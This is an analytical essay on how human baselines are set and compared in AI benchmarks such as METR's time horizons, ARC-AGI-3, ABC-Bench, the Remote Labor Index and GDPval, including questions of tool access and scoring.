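That lead has since disappeared. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for the RE-Bench tasks at the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it in 4% of attempts and o3 in 40%. By March 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed in 86% to 100% of attempts on the four RE-Bench tasks that its predecessor hadn't fully mastered. The experts were allowed to use AI tools, so the pass mark may have been slightly higher than what they would have scored unaided.

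SciPredict, a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, applies the same principle to knowledge rather than programming. It matches human experts to questions by subfield, of which there are 33. The experts were right only about 20% of the time, and the AI models scored between 14% and 26%. Because the experts were answering questions in their own subfields, the more likely explanation for their low score is that the results are very hard to predict, even for people who know the area.

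Close matching has drawbacks, though. Each subfield provides only a few people, so one unusually good or bad expert can noticeably change its baseline. The combined human score also describes a panel of specialists rather than any one person, and defenders of broad sampling object to such composites. METR's baselines have a milder version of this problem. Kwa and colleagues tried to assign people to tasks that suited their skills, but they doubt the matching was perfect.

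### How much depends on who was hired

Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a prominent critique, describes how widely people share METR's chart of time horizons, often to suggest that AI systems may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The human data behind the chart are weak support for such a broad conclusion. METR drew the people who set its human baselines from a small, unusually well-educated pool, paid them in a way that sometimes rewarded giving up, and had few successful attempts at many of the tasks.

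Human times are a noisy measure of task length. In its March 2026 post on modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, which fits the large differences in speed between programmers. By the same estimate, averaging four successful attempts would narrow the range to a factor of about 1.65. When researchers guess a length instead, 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four.

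Random errors like these inflate the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high by chance. The horizons of the strongest systems are therefore probably too long. A rough correction reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about a third, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Dropping failed attempts biases horizons in the opposite direction, and the March post doesn't model those failures, so the net effect is unknown.

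Errors that affect every task in the same direction would matter even more. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could have been about 4 hours if METR had happened to hire faster people throughout, or about 23 hours if it had hired slower ones.

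The METR note's main reply is that even substantial errors in the human times have little effect on how fast the horizons grow, because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An important exception arises if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the newest systems would get too little credit compared with older ones, so growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR to provide it. The note also cites a related worry from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so if researchers consistently overestimated or underestimated how long they take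 people, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The replies are convincing about the long-run trend. They offer much less support for a statement such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon", because that figure depends directly on how fast a particular group of contractors worked.

Separately, human time may not be a good measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

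One possible reason, based on recordings of the baseliners, is that they spent between 25% and 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of the differences in length between short tasks may therefore reflect these steps more than the programming. Hiring only skilled people doesn't fix this, since experts have to read the instructions too.

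### The state of the measure in late 2026

As AI systems improved, METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates. The restriction to skilled baseliners therefore mattered least for the longest tasks, because few of them had been timed with baseliners at all.

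*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally, because there are few very long tasks and researchers guessed how long many of them take humans. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate by 40%, to just over 7 hours.

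When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours. Above 16 hours, there is little evidence of where a system starts to fail, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

The new version of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

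The 16-hour warning applied to the old tasks, and the new version includes much longer ones. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original tasks, so the human times in the longest comparisons may still be largely informed guesses.

The update also includes tasks that require good judgement, for which programming skill isn't enough. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, none of which the researchers found useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For tasks like these, evaluators would have to choose baseliners with good judgement, which is much harder to check on a CV than five years of software engineering.

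One contributor to the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests training AI judges to estimate how long tasks would take people, which would remove the need for new human baselines. Evaluators would still have to calibrate the judges on tasks that people had completed, so the estimates would depend on those people's skills and speed.

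## The case for tasks that need no tool skill

METR has to find skilled programmers because its tasks require programming. If evaluators choose tasks that anyone can attempt without training, they can recruit ordinary adults instead, and the human baseline won't depend on how many of those adults can program. Evaluators can also give the adults and the AI system the same information and the same choice of actions.

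The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now maintains. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It therefore wants to measure how well test-takers learn something new, and tries to avoid testing anything people learn at school or work. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as understanding that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. Children typically have this knowledge before they turn four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

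In ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, a test-taker typically sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, and test-takers get two attempts. More than 400 untrained people took part in the testing, and two to ten of them attempted each task. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. People took about five minutes per task on average.

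### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. According to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

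Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and players have to find out how these behave by trying things. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the basics, while later ones combine several rules. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoided conventions such as green meaning "go".

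ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, paid about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game solved. The technical paper reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games. Participants tried about nine games, once each, so their results reflect learning rather than practice. They had up to 30 minutes per game, but the median attempt lasted about seven.

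The people and the AI systems got the same short prompt and the same list of available actions. Nobody told either group that this was an ARC test.

ARC Prize didn't select participants for any particular skill or background. Its San Francisco sample probably includes more programmers than a sample from most other cities would. That would be a serious problem on a test where code helps people, but it matters much less here because the players couldn't run code. People who often play puzzle games may still have had an advantage, even though the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

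### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that for each game, at least two people on a panel of around ten completed every level. A typical person might not be able to solve all the games, or even most of them.

ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. The average solve rate across the games was about 45%, and in 15 of them fewer than half of the players finished. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did.

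The 100% figure also follows partly from how ARC Prize chose the games, because it revised or dropped any that fewer than two people solved. Difficult games could still pass this filter. If one person in ten can solve a game, a random panel of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least two people who can.

Players who didn't finish often got far, though. In bp35, which has nine levels, ten of the 14 players completed at least six. A time limit or a single confusing level may explain some of the failures, so a solve rate of 14% doesn't show that the other 86% couldn't have finished.

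The phrase "humans can solve 100%" describes what a group achieved together, so it has the same weakness as a composite of specialists. One person may have solved r11l and another bp35. An AI system that solved 60% of the public games would do better than the average attempt by a member of the public, despite scoring 40 points below the advertised human figure.

It isn't clear how well these solve rates represent the private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores. The technical paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set, which it uses for the main leaderboard.

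### From the second-best player to the median

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a test-taker needs, as well as how many levels it completes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with an upper limit. A system that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 gets only 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, level 3 worth three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, someone who matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%.

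ARC Prize originally set h to the number of actions used by the second-best player on each level, but found that this rewarded luck. On at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which route was shortest, and a wrong guess ruled out the best score however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player.

Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and an AI system takes 50. Under the old rule, h is 25 and the system scores 25%. Under the new rule, h is 40 and it scores 64%.

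ARC Prize found that scores rose by only about half a percentage point. This includes the effect of another change, which raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that one poor level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. The rise was probably small because leading systems completed few levels at the time, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline. The choice of baseline matters much more for systems that complete nearly every level.

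The "median player" is also better than the median of everyone who played, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level. In bp35, only two people completed the final level, which makes up a fifth of the game's score. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so the baseline for that level comes from the slower of these two people, who still did better than the 12 who never finished. As with METR's task times, leaving out failed attempts means the baseline reflects the people who did best on the hardest parts, even though ARC Prize recruited from the general public.

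### Why the main leaderboard excludes task-specific harnesses

ARC Prize doesn't allow harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3 on its official leaderboard because it wants to compare AI systems with a person who walks into the testing centre without preparation. If an engineer studies the games and builds useful strategies into a harness, part of the score reflects the engineer's intelligence. To illustrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

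ARC Prize also tested whether such harnesses work on unfamiliar games. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. It let a model run Python code to search its history of moves and screens. On a version of another game, tr87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over to new games.

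bp35 was also one of the hardest public games for people, so the harness may have failed there because the game was hard rather than because its designers had fitted it too closely to other games. The tr87 result still shows that a model's score without a harness can greatly understate what it can do with one.

ARC Prize lists results from custom harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

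### How AI systems did in 2026

In March, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

OpenAI objected that the official setup held its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of cd82. No leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, although eight of the 11 people who played cd82 had solved it.

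ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* introduced this distinction in September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for newer models.

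| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the Standard harness, at 81.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

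With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The best systems have therefore done better than the typical successful player on a test that ARC Prize designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

These results also show that giving everyone the same information doesn't guarantee equal conditions. People remember why they made their last move, so a model that must discard its reasoning after each turn has a handicap that people don't. But the Standard harness lets models keep written notes, while ARC Prize's human players didn't even have a scratch pad. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but the Provider Adapter seems closer to how a person plays.

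Giving people and models the same prompt also doesn't guarantee that they are equally prepared. While testing Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize noticed that the model correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned the colours. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, whereas the human baseliners had no such training.

### Solving puzzles by programming

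People don't need to program to solve an ARC puzzle, but an AI system may still solve it by writing code. Johan Land, an independent researcher, describes one such system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). His solver has models produce up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, 10 from looking at them as images, and 11 from writing code. Other model runs then compare the candidates and choose two final answers.

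A model produces a code candidate by writing a program that turns one grid into another. If the model can run the program, it can check the output against the example pairs, find any mistakes and try again. A person can also check a guess against the examples, but a program applies the rule to every cell without slips.

The solver scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9%, then the highest verified score, on the semi-private tasks. The official run used a privacy setting that prevented models from running code while they worked on an answer. They could still write a program for the solver to run, but they couldn't see the result and fix mistakes.

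This restriction is probably not the only cause of the drop of about three points. Land gives two other likely causes: he had tuned the solver on the public tasks, so some decline on new ones was likely, and OpenAI's service was unreliable during the official run. Nobody has isolated the restriction's effect by running the solver on the same tasks with and without repeated code execution.

Land's breakdown by method is more informative. Among 130 test grids for which the solver produced all 29 candidates, seven had a correct answer only from code, six only from images and two only from text. On one task, code produced correct answers for both test grids, while all 18 text and image candidates failed on each. On another, which involved something like zooming in on part of the picture, all 11 code candidates failed but seven of the ten image candidates succeeded. Code therefore helped on some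 puzzles that people solve by looking, but it was only one of several useful approaches.

Newer models no longer need tools to score well on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%, and ARC Prize's policy is to test models on the benchmark without code execution or any other added tools.

Code still helps smaller models a great deal. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open model that runs on limited hardware without internet access. Its agents write and test programs for ARC-AGI-2, and save their findings and reusable scripts while playing ARC-AGI-3. The system scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two contests' public leaderboards.

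Programming is especially useful in ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can run any amount of code without lowering its score. Once it has worked out a game's rules, it can write a simulation and search for a short solution before making another move. With five keys, there are nearly 9.8 million possible sequences of ten moves, which a program can search systematically. A person has to plan by intuition or use up real moves.

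GPT-6 Astra did something like this when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test. For tu93, the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. Nine of the 13 people who played tu93 solved it without such programs. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter.

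However, having an interpreter doesn't guarantee success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a coding agent that scored 99% on the public games in July by building and testing a Python model of each one. In May, a more general agent with memory and code execution had scored only 5.2%.

Choosing tasks that need no tool skill solves the problem for the human baseline but not for the AI system. If the system can run code, it may still use programming, a skill most people lack, on a task chosen to make that skill irrelevant. To prevent this, evaluators must also restrict the system's tools.

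### Reporting scores with and without tools

ARC Prize's policy is to leave tools off by default and declare any exceptions. When evaluators do allow tools, they can report scores with and without them. The score without tools is the one to compare with the scores of people who had none, and the difference between the system's two scores shows how much the tools helped.

Mathematics contests already have results from people who worked under no-tools rules. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, gives contestants three hours for 15 problems and bans calculators and computers. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find it by checking many cases. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter, which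 eliminated more than nine-tenths of the errors. OpenAI cautioned against comparing the higher score with those of models that had no tools, and the same caution applies to comparisons with the students.

The contestants have practised mathematics for years, so they aren't ordinary adults. Banning tools removes differences in programming skill from the comparison, but the result still depends on other training. ARC-AGI tries to avoid the need for specialised knowledge as well as tool skill.

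A no-tools score may still reflect some tool use. ARC Prize doesn't give models an interpreter, but it acknowledges in its technical paper that a company could be running tools behind its own interface, where outsiders can't see them. Models can also use programming knowledge without running any code. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games included a shorthand, which ARC Prize describes as code-like, for objects, rules and planned moves.

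### What tests without tools leave out

The main drawback of this approach is that people will use the systems with tools. Burnell and colleagues raise the same objection to testing models without their tools. A company that wants to automate its accounts has little reason to care how well a system adds up figures without running code.

A ranking can change with the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with ARC Prize's Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher best score, 100% to 97.7%. These setups differ in memory rather than in access to an interpreter, but a buyer who looked only at the restricted test could still choose the wrong system for work where the restriction doesn't apply.

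A test that avoids tool skills and specialised knowledge also excludes most of the tasks people are paid to do, so it can't show whether a system can diagnose a disease, draft a contract or maintain software. ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that a perfect score would prove a system is AGI.

Suitable tasks are also becoming harder to find. Evaluators need tasks that untrained people can do and leading AI systems can't. The best systems went from under 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Many untrained adults may find such tasks difficult too, in which case "solvable by humans" could mean solvable by a few unusually inventive people.

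## The case for letting people use their own tools

When evaluators give people and AI systems identical tools, they usually choose tools that suit the AI system. METR's contractors, for instance, worked in the computing environment built for the agents. A command line and a Python interpreter are ideal for a language model, which can write code for almost any job. Most professionals don't normally write scripts; an architect uses a drawing program, and an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Requiring identical tools can therefore put people at a disadvantage, even though the rule sounds neutral.

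The alternative is to give people and AI systems the same task, judge their results by the same standard, and let each work as they normally do. An evaluator who wants to test biology would recruit biologists, let them use biology software, and check whether their answers are right. The biologists would have to program only if the task itself required a program.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo makes the general argument that people can do more with tools than without them, so "they should be evaluated with those tools", as when a maths exam allows calculators. Almost nobody writes without a spellchecker any more, so a writing test that bans it tests people in a situation that rarely occurs. Hernández-Orallo applies the same reasoning to AI tools, which are the hardest case for this view.

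### A biology test that required Python

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting people use their own tools, after running a test that did not allow it. The benchmark measures how well AI agents carry out computer-based steps in molecular biology. Two of its tasks involve Gibson assembly, a standard laboratory technique for joining pieces of DNA. In Fragment Design, the test-taker plans short pieces that a commercial supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, the test-taker writes a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out the assembly. Software checks each answer against a list of criteria and gives partial credit, up to a maximum score of 1.

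The baseliners had a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They needed at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Liu and colleagues banned AI assistance and enforced the ban by reviewing screenshots and comparing the submissions with answers from AI models.

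The few people who meet both the biology and the programming requirements did badly on a test that combines the two, although they might seem the ideal comparison group for it.

| | Fragment Design | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseliners (mean) | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
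| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 |

The asterisks mark models that refused at least half of the Fragment Design questions, probably because of biosecurity safeguards. Their scores cover only the questions they attempted.

The human averages are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.09. But even the lowest model score on each task is more than twice the human average, so chance in who was recruited is unlikely to explain the gap.

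### Percentiles from a dozen people

Liu and colleagues also report what percentage of the baseliners each model outscored. With 12 baseliners, each is worth about 8 percentile points, and a model that outscores one person in a tie outscores everyone in it, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in percentile. On Fragment Design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and was at the 58th percentile, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and was at the 92nd.

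These percentials also show roughly how the people scored. Kimi K2.5, at the 58th percentile, outscored seven of the 12 people, and Qwen3.5, at the 92nd, outscored 11. Four people therefore scored between the two models, which means they must have scored about 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score but was also only at the 92nd percentile, so the remaining person must have had a perfect score too. Those five scores add up to about 4, which is also the total implied by the average of 0.33 across all 12 people, so the other seven must have scored almost nothing.

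Seven of the 12 experts scored zero or very close to it. Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median baseliner. On Fragment Design that is true but uninformative, because the median was roughly zero. The average of 0.33 is also misleading, since nobody seems to have scored near it.

On Liquid Handling Robot, all the models were at the 90th or 100th percentile. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the 90th with a score of just 0.51, and GPT-5.4 reached the 100th with 0.73. (Outscoring eight of nine people would put a model at the 89th percentile, so this ranking may include a tenth person.) Once a model has beaten everyone in such a small group, the percentile can't show further improvement.

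### Why the experts did badly

Liu and colleagues found two kinds of mistakes in the human submissions. Some were biological, such as ruling out suitable places for neighbouring pieces of DNA to overlap. Others were programming errors, where the code didn't do what its author intended. The programming errors remained even though Liu and colleagues had required two years of Python experience and had corrected simple syntax slips, such as wrong indentation, before scoring. Wrong indentation can stop a Python program from running, so some participants may never have successfully run the version they submitted.

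Programming experience was therefore a poor guarantee of tool skill. Someone can use Python for two years to plot data and still struggle to write a reliable program for an unfamiliar task in five hours. The pattern of scores on Fragment Design would fit with people either getting a script working or scoring almost nothing. But an early biological mistake could have had the same effect, and Liu and colleagues don't break down the lost marks by cause.

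Liu and colleagues also doubt that the task resembled what biologists do. An expert planning DNA fragments would more naturally use a dedicated design tool, such as a standalone web application, or work out the sequences by hand. Requiring everyone to write a script helps show what the AI agents can do, but it may have obscured people's abilities. They conclude that a more informative baseline would let people use their usual tools and workflows, even if these differ from the AI agents'.

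Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would also have helped, because some people might then have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers. They note that there is no agreed definition of an expert, and recommend testing other groups.

Their recommendation would probably help much more with Fragment Design than with Liquid Handling Robot. A script is only one way to produce the DNA sequences that Fragment Design requires, but the answer to Liquid Handling Robot is itself a program, so the test-taker needs some way to produce code whatever tools they prefer.

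### The objection that different tools confuse the result

Burnell and colleagues have a good reason for wanting people and AI systems to have the same tools. If the tools differ, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the test-takers and how much from the tools.

Suppose biologists using a design tool scored 0.90 on Fragment Design, close to the 0.94 of a model using Python. The biologists might know as much as the model, or the tool's developers might have done the difficult part for them. A good tool would choose suitable overlaps automatically, preventing biological mistakes as well as programming ones. Anyone who accepts ARC Prize's objection to specially engineered harnesses should also worry about software that contains another biologist's expertise.

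Evaluators can deal with much of this by testing people both with programming and with their own tools. Suppose that biologists score 0.35 when they have to write a script and 0.85 when they can use a design tool, while the model scores 0.95 with Python. The gap is 0.60 when both sides have to program, but only 0.10 when each works as it normally does. The other 0.50 comes from making the biologists write scripts. If the model could use the design tool, evaluators could also check whether the tool improves the model's score.

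The extra test need not be expensive. At ABC-Bench's rate of $200 per task, paying 12 biologists to do one task each would cost $2,400, plus recruitment costs. They should be new participants, or attempt different versions of the task in a varied order, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison.

A harder problem is that people's usual tools differ. One biologist may have an expensive software licence while another uses a free website. If a second evaluator repeated the study, the new baseliners might have a different mix of software and get a different average score. Supporters can reply that tools vary across the profession too, so a baseline meant to represent biologists at work should include that variety. That is reasonable, but it requires a record of what each person used and more than nine or 12 people.

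### Comparing finished work

Tests based on paid work apply this view most fully. They compare what a client would receive, regardless of how each side produced it.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans, browser games and data analysis. They hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and mostly bought work the freelancers had already done. The freelancers had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours on Upwork. Half of the projects had taken at least 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

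For each project, an AI agent gets the written brief and input files that go with the professional's work. Three evaluators then compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. If the professional's version has small flaws, they excuse similar flaws in the agent's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

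When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page for the model. The same page lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

An architect in this comparison doesn't need to know Python. A person can draw a floor plan in design software, an agent can generate one with code, and the evaluators look only at the plans. This lets the index avoid the problem ABC-Bench had.

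Mazeika and colleagues apply the same principle to the AI systems. They don't require any particular software environment, and they gave some agents tools for generating images, speech and video. They tested GPT-5 with a command line and with a simulated desktop operated by mouse and keyboard. It succeeded on 1.7% of projects with the command line and 0.8% with the desktop, and they published the higher score as the main result. The difference is only about two projects, so it is weak evidence that the command line was better, but reporting the higher score shows how evaluators can also let an AI system work in the way that suits it.

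### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks from their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and AI versions, spending an average of more than an hour on each comparison.

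The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Under these rules, two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time, so this was close to parity. However, the experts agreed with one another in only 71% of cases, and they could sometimes recognize an AI's work by its writing style.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that an AI system can have a tool without using it well. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting errors, although it could have converted its files into images and looked at them. When prompted to do this, it inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its success rate rose by five percentage points. AI systems may therefore also need help with their tools if the aim is to compare people and AI systems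 at their best.

### What these scores leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month and used similar rules, but the best AI systems scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference in tasks probably explains most of this gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their Remote Labor Index contains much more design, audio and video work, and they left out content writing because AI systems could already do many such projects. Letting people use their own tools makes each comparison more realistic, but evaluators still have to choose which work to include, and that choice can matter far more.

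Both tests also leave out some of the work where professionals' tools would matter most. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require proprietary software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose results evaluators couldn't view in a web browser, such as desktop applications. An engineer who relies on a specialised simulation program may have a large advantage over an AI system that can't run it, but these tests won't measure that advantage.

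The human baseline in the Remote Labor Index is also stronger than an ordinary freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully, so the human success rate is 100% by design. A second freelancer with the same brief might miss the deadline or produce worse work. If second freelancers matched the original work on 70% of projects, an AI system's 41% would look much better than it does next to 100%. METR's task times have a similar bias. Hiring second freelancers for a random sample of projects would show how large the effect is.

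The combined reference is again made up of specialists. Mazeika and colleagues openly accept this, and contrast their index with the "well-educated adult" used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Comparing finished work is practical because evaluators can reuse it without testing more people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, took GDPval's human work as its reference a year later. It replaced the human judges with an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But stored work reflects the tools the professionals used at the time. By late 2026, many of the same people would probably do the job with an AI assistant.

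### AI assistants as people's own tools

Banning AI tools, as ABC-Bench and METR do, makes sense if the baseliners are meant to be an independent standard for judging AI systems. But a ban is hard to justify if evaluators follow Liu and colleagues' recommendation to let people use the tools typical of their practice, and those tools include an AI assistant.

Hernández-Orallo would allow people to use a coding assistant. He distinguishes handing a whole task to a machine from using a machine to extend one's own thinking. Someone who follows a navigation app, for instance, still decides where to go and whether to take the suggested route. He thinks people with such "extenders" should count as more capable overall. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a coding assistant, because the same person may hand over one part of a job and work closely with the assistant on the next.

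*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) let the people in its human baseline use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark tests whether an AI system can build an AI agent for a business. The system has to interview a simulated client, who reveals many requirements only when asked, then explore the client's data and write and test the agent. For the human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours.

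The researchers compared their scores with those of Opus 4.8 working without a person, averaged over three successful attempts.

| Agent to build | People with Claude Code (two attempts) | Opus 4.8 without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer call records | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide making | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
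| Questions about sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

People with the assistant averaged 0.58 over the seven tasks, and the model alone averaged 0.54. Almost all of the difference comes from invoice checking, where the model's results varied widely between attempts. On the other six tasks, both averaged 0.51.

This similarity is hard to interpret because the people used the same model they were compared with. A person's score reflects both their own work and Opus 4.8's, so the comparison mainly shows how much a person adds to the model. On most tasks, people seem to have added little. The stronger of the two people beat the model on six of the seven tasks, but taking the better of two attempts favours the people.

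People were clearly better at interviewing the client, which an average score with the assistant doesn't show. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5. They also kept asking questions during the work, typically more than 20 in all, whereas the AI agent tended to ask its questions first and then build.

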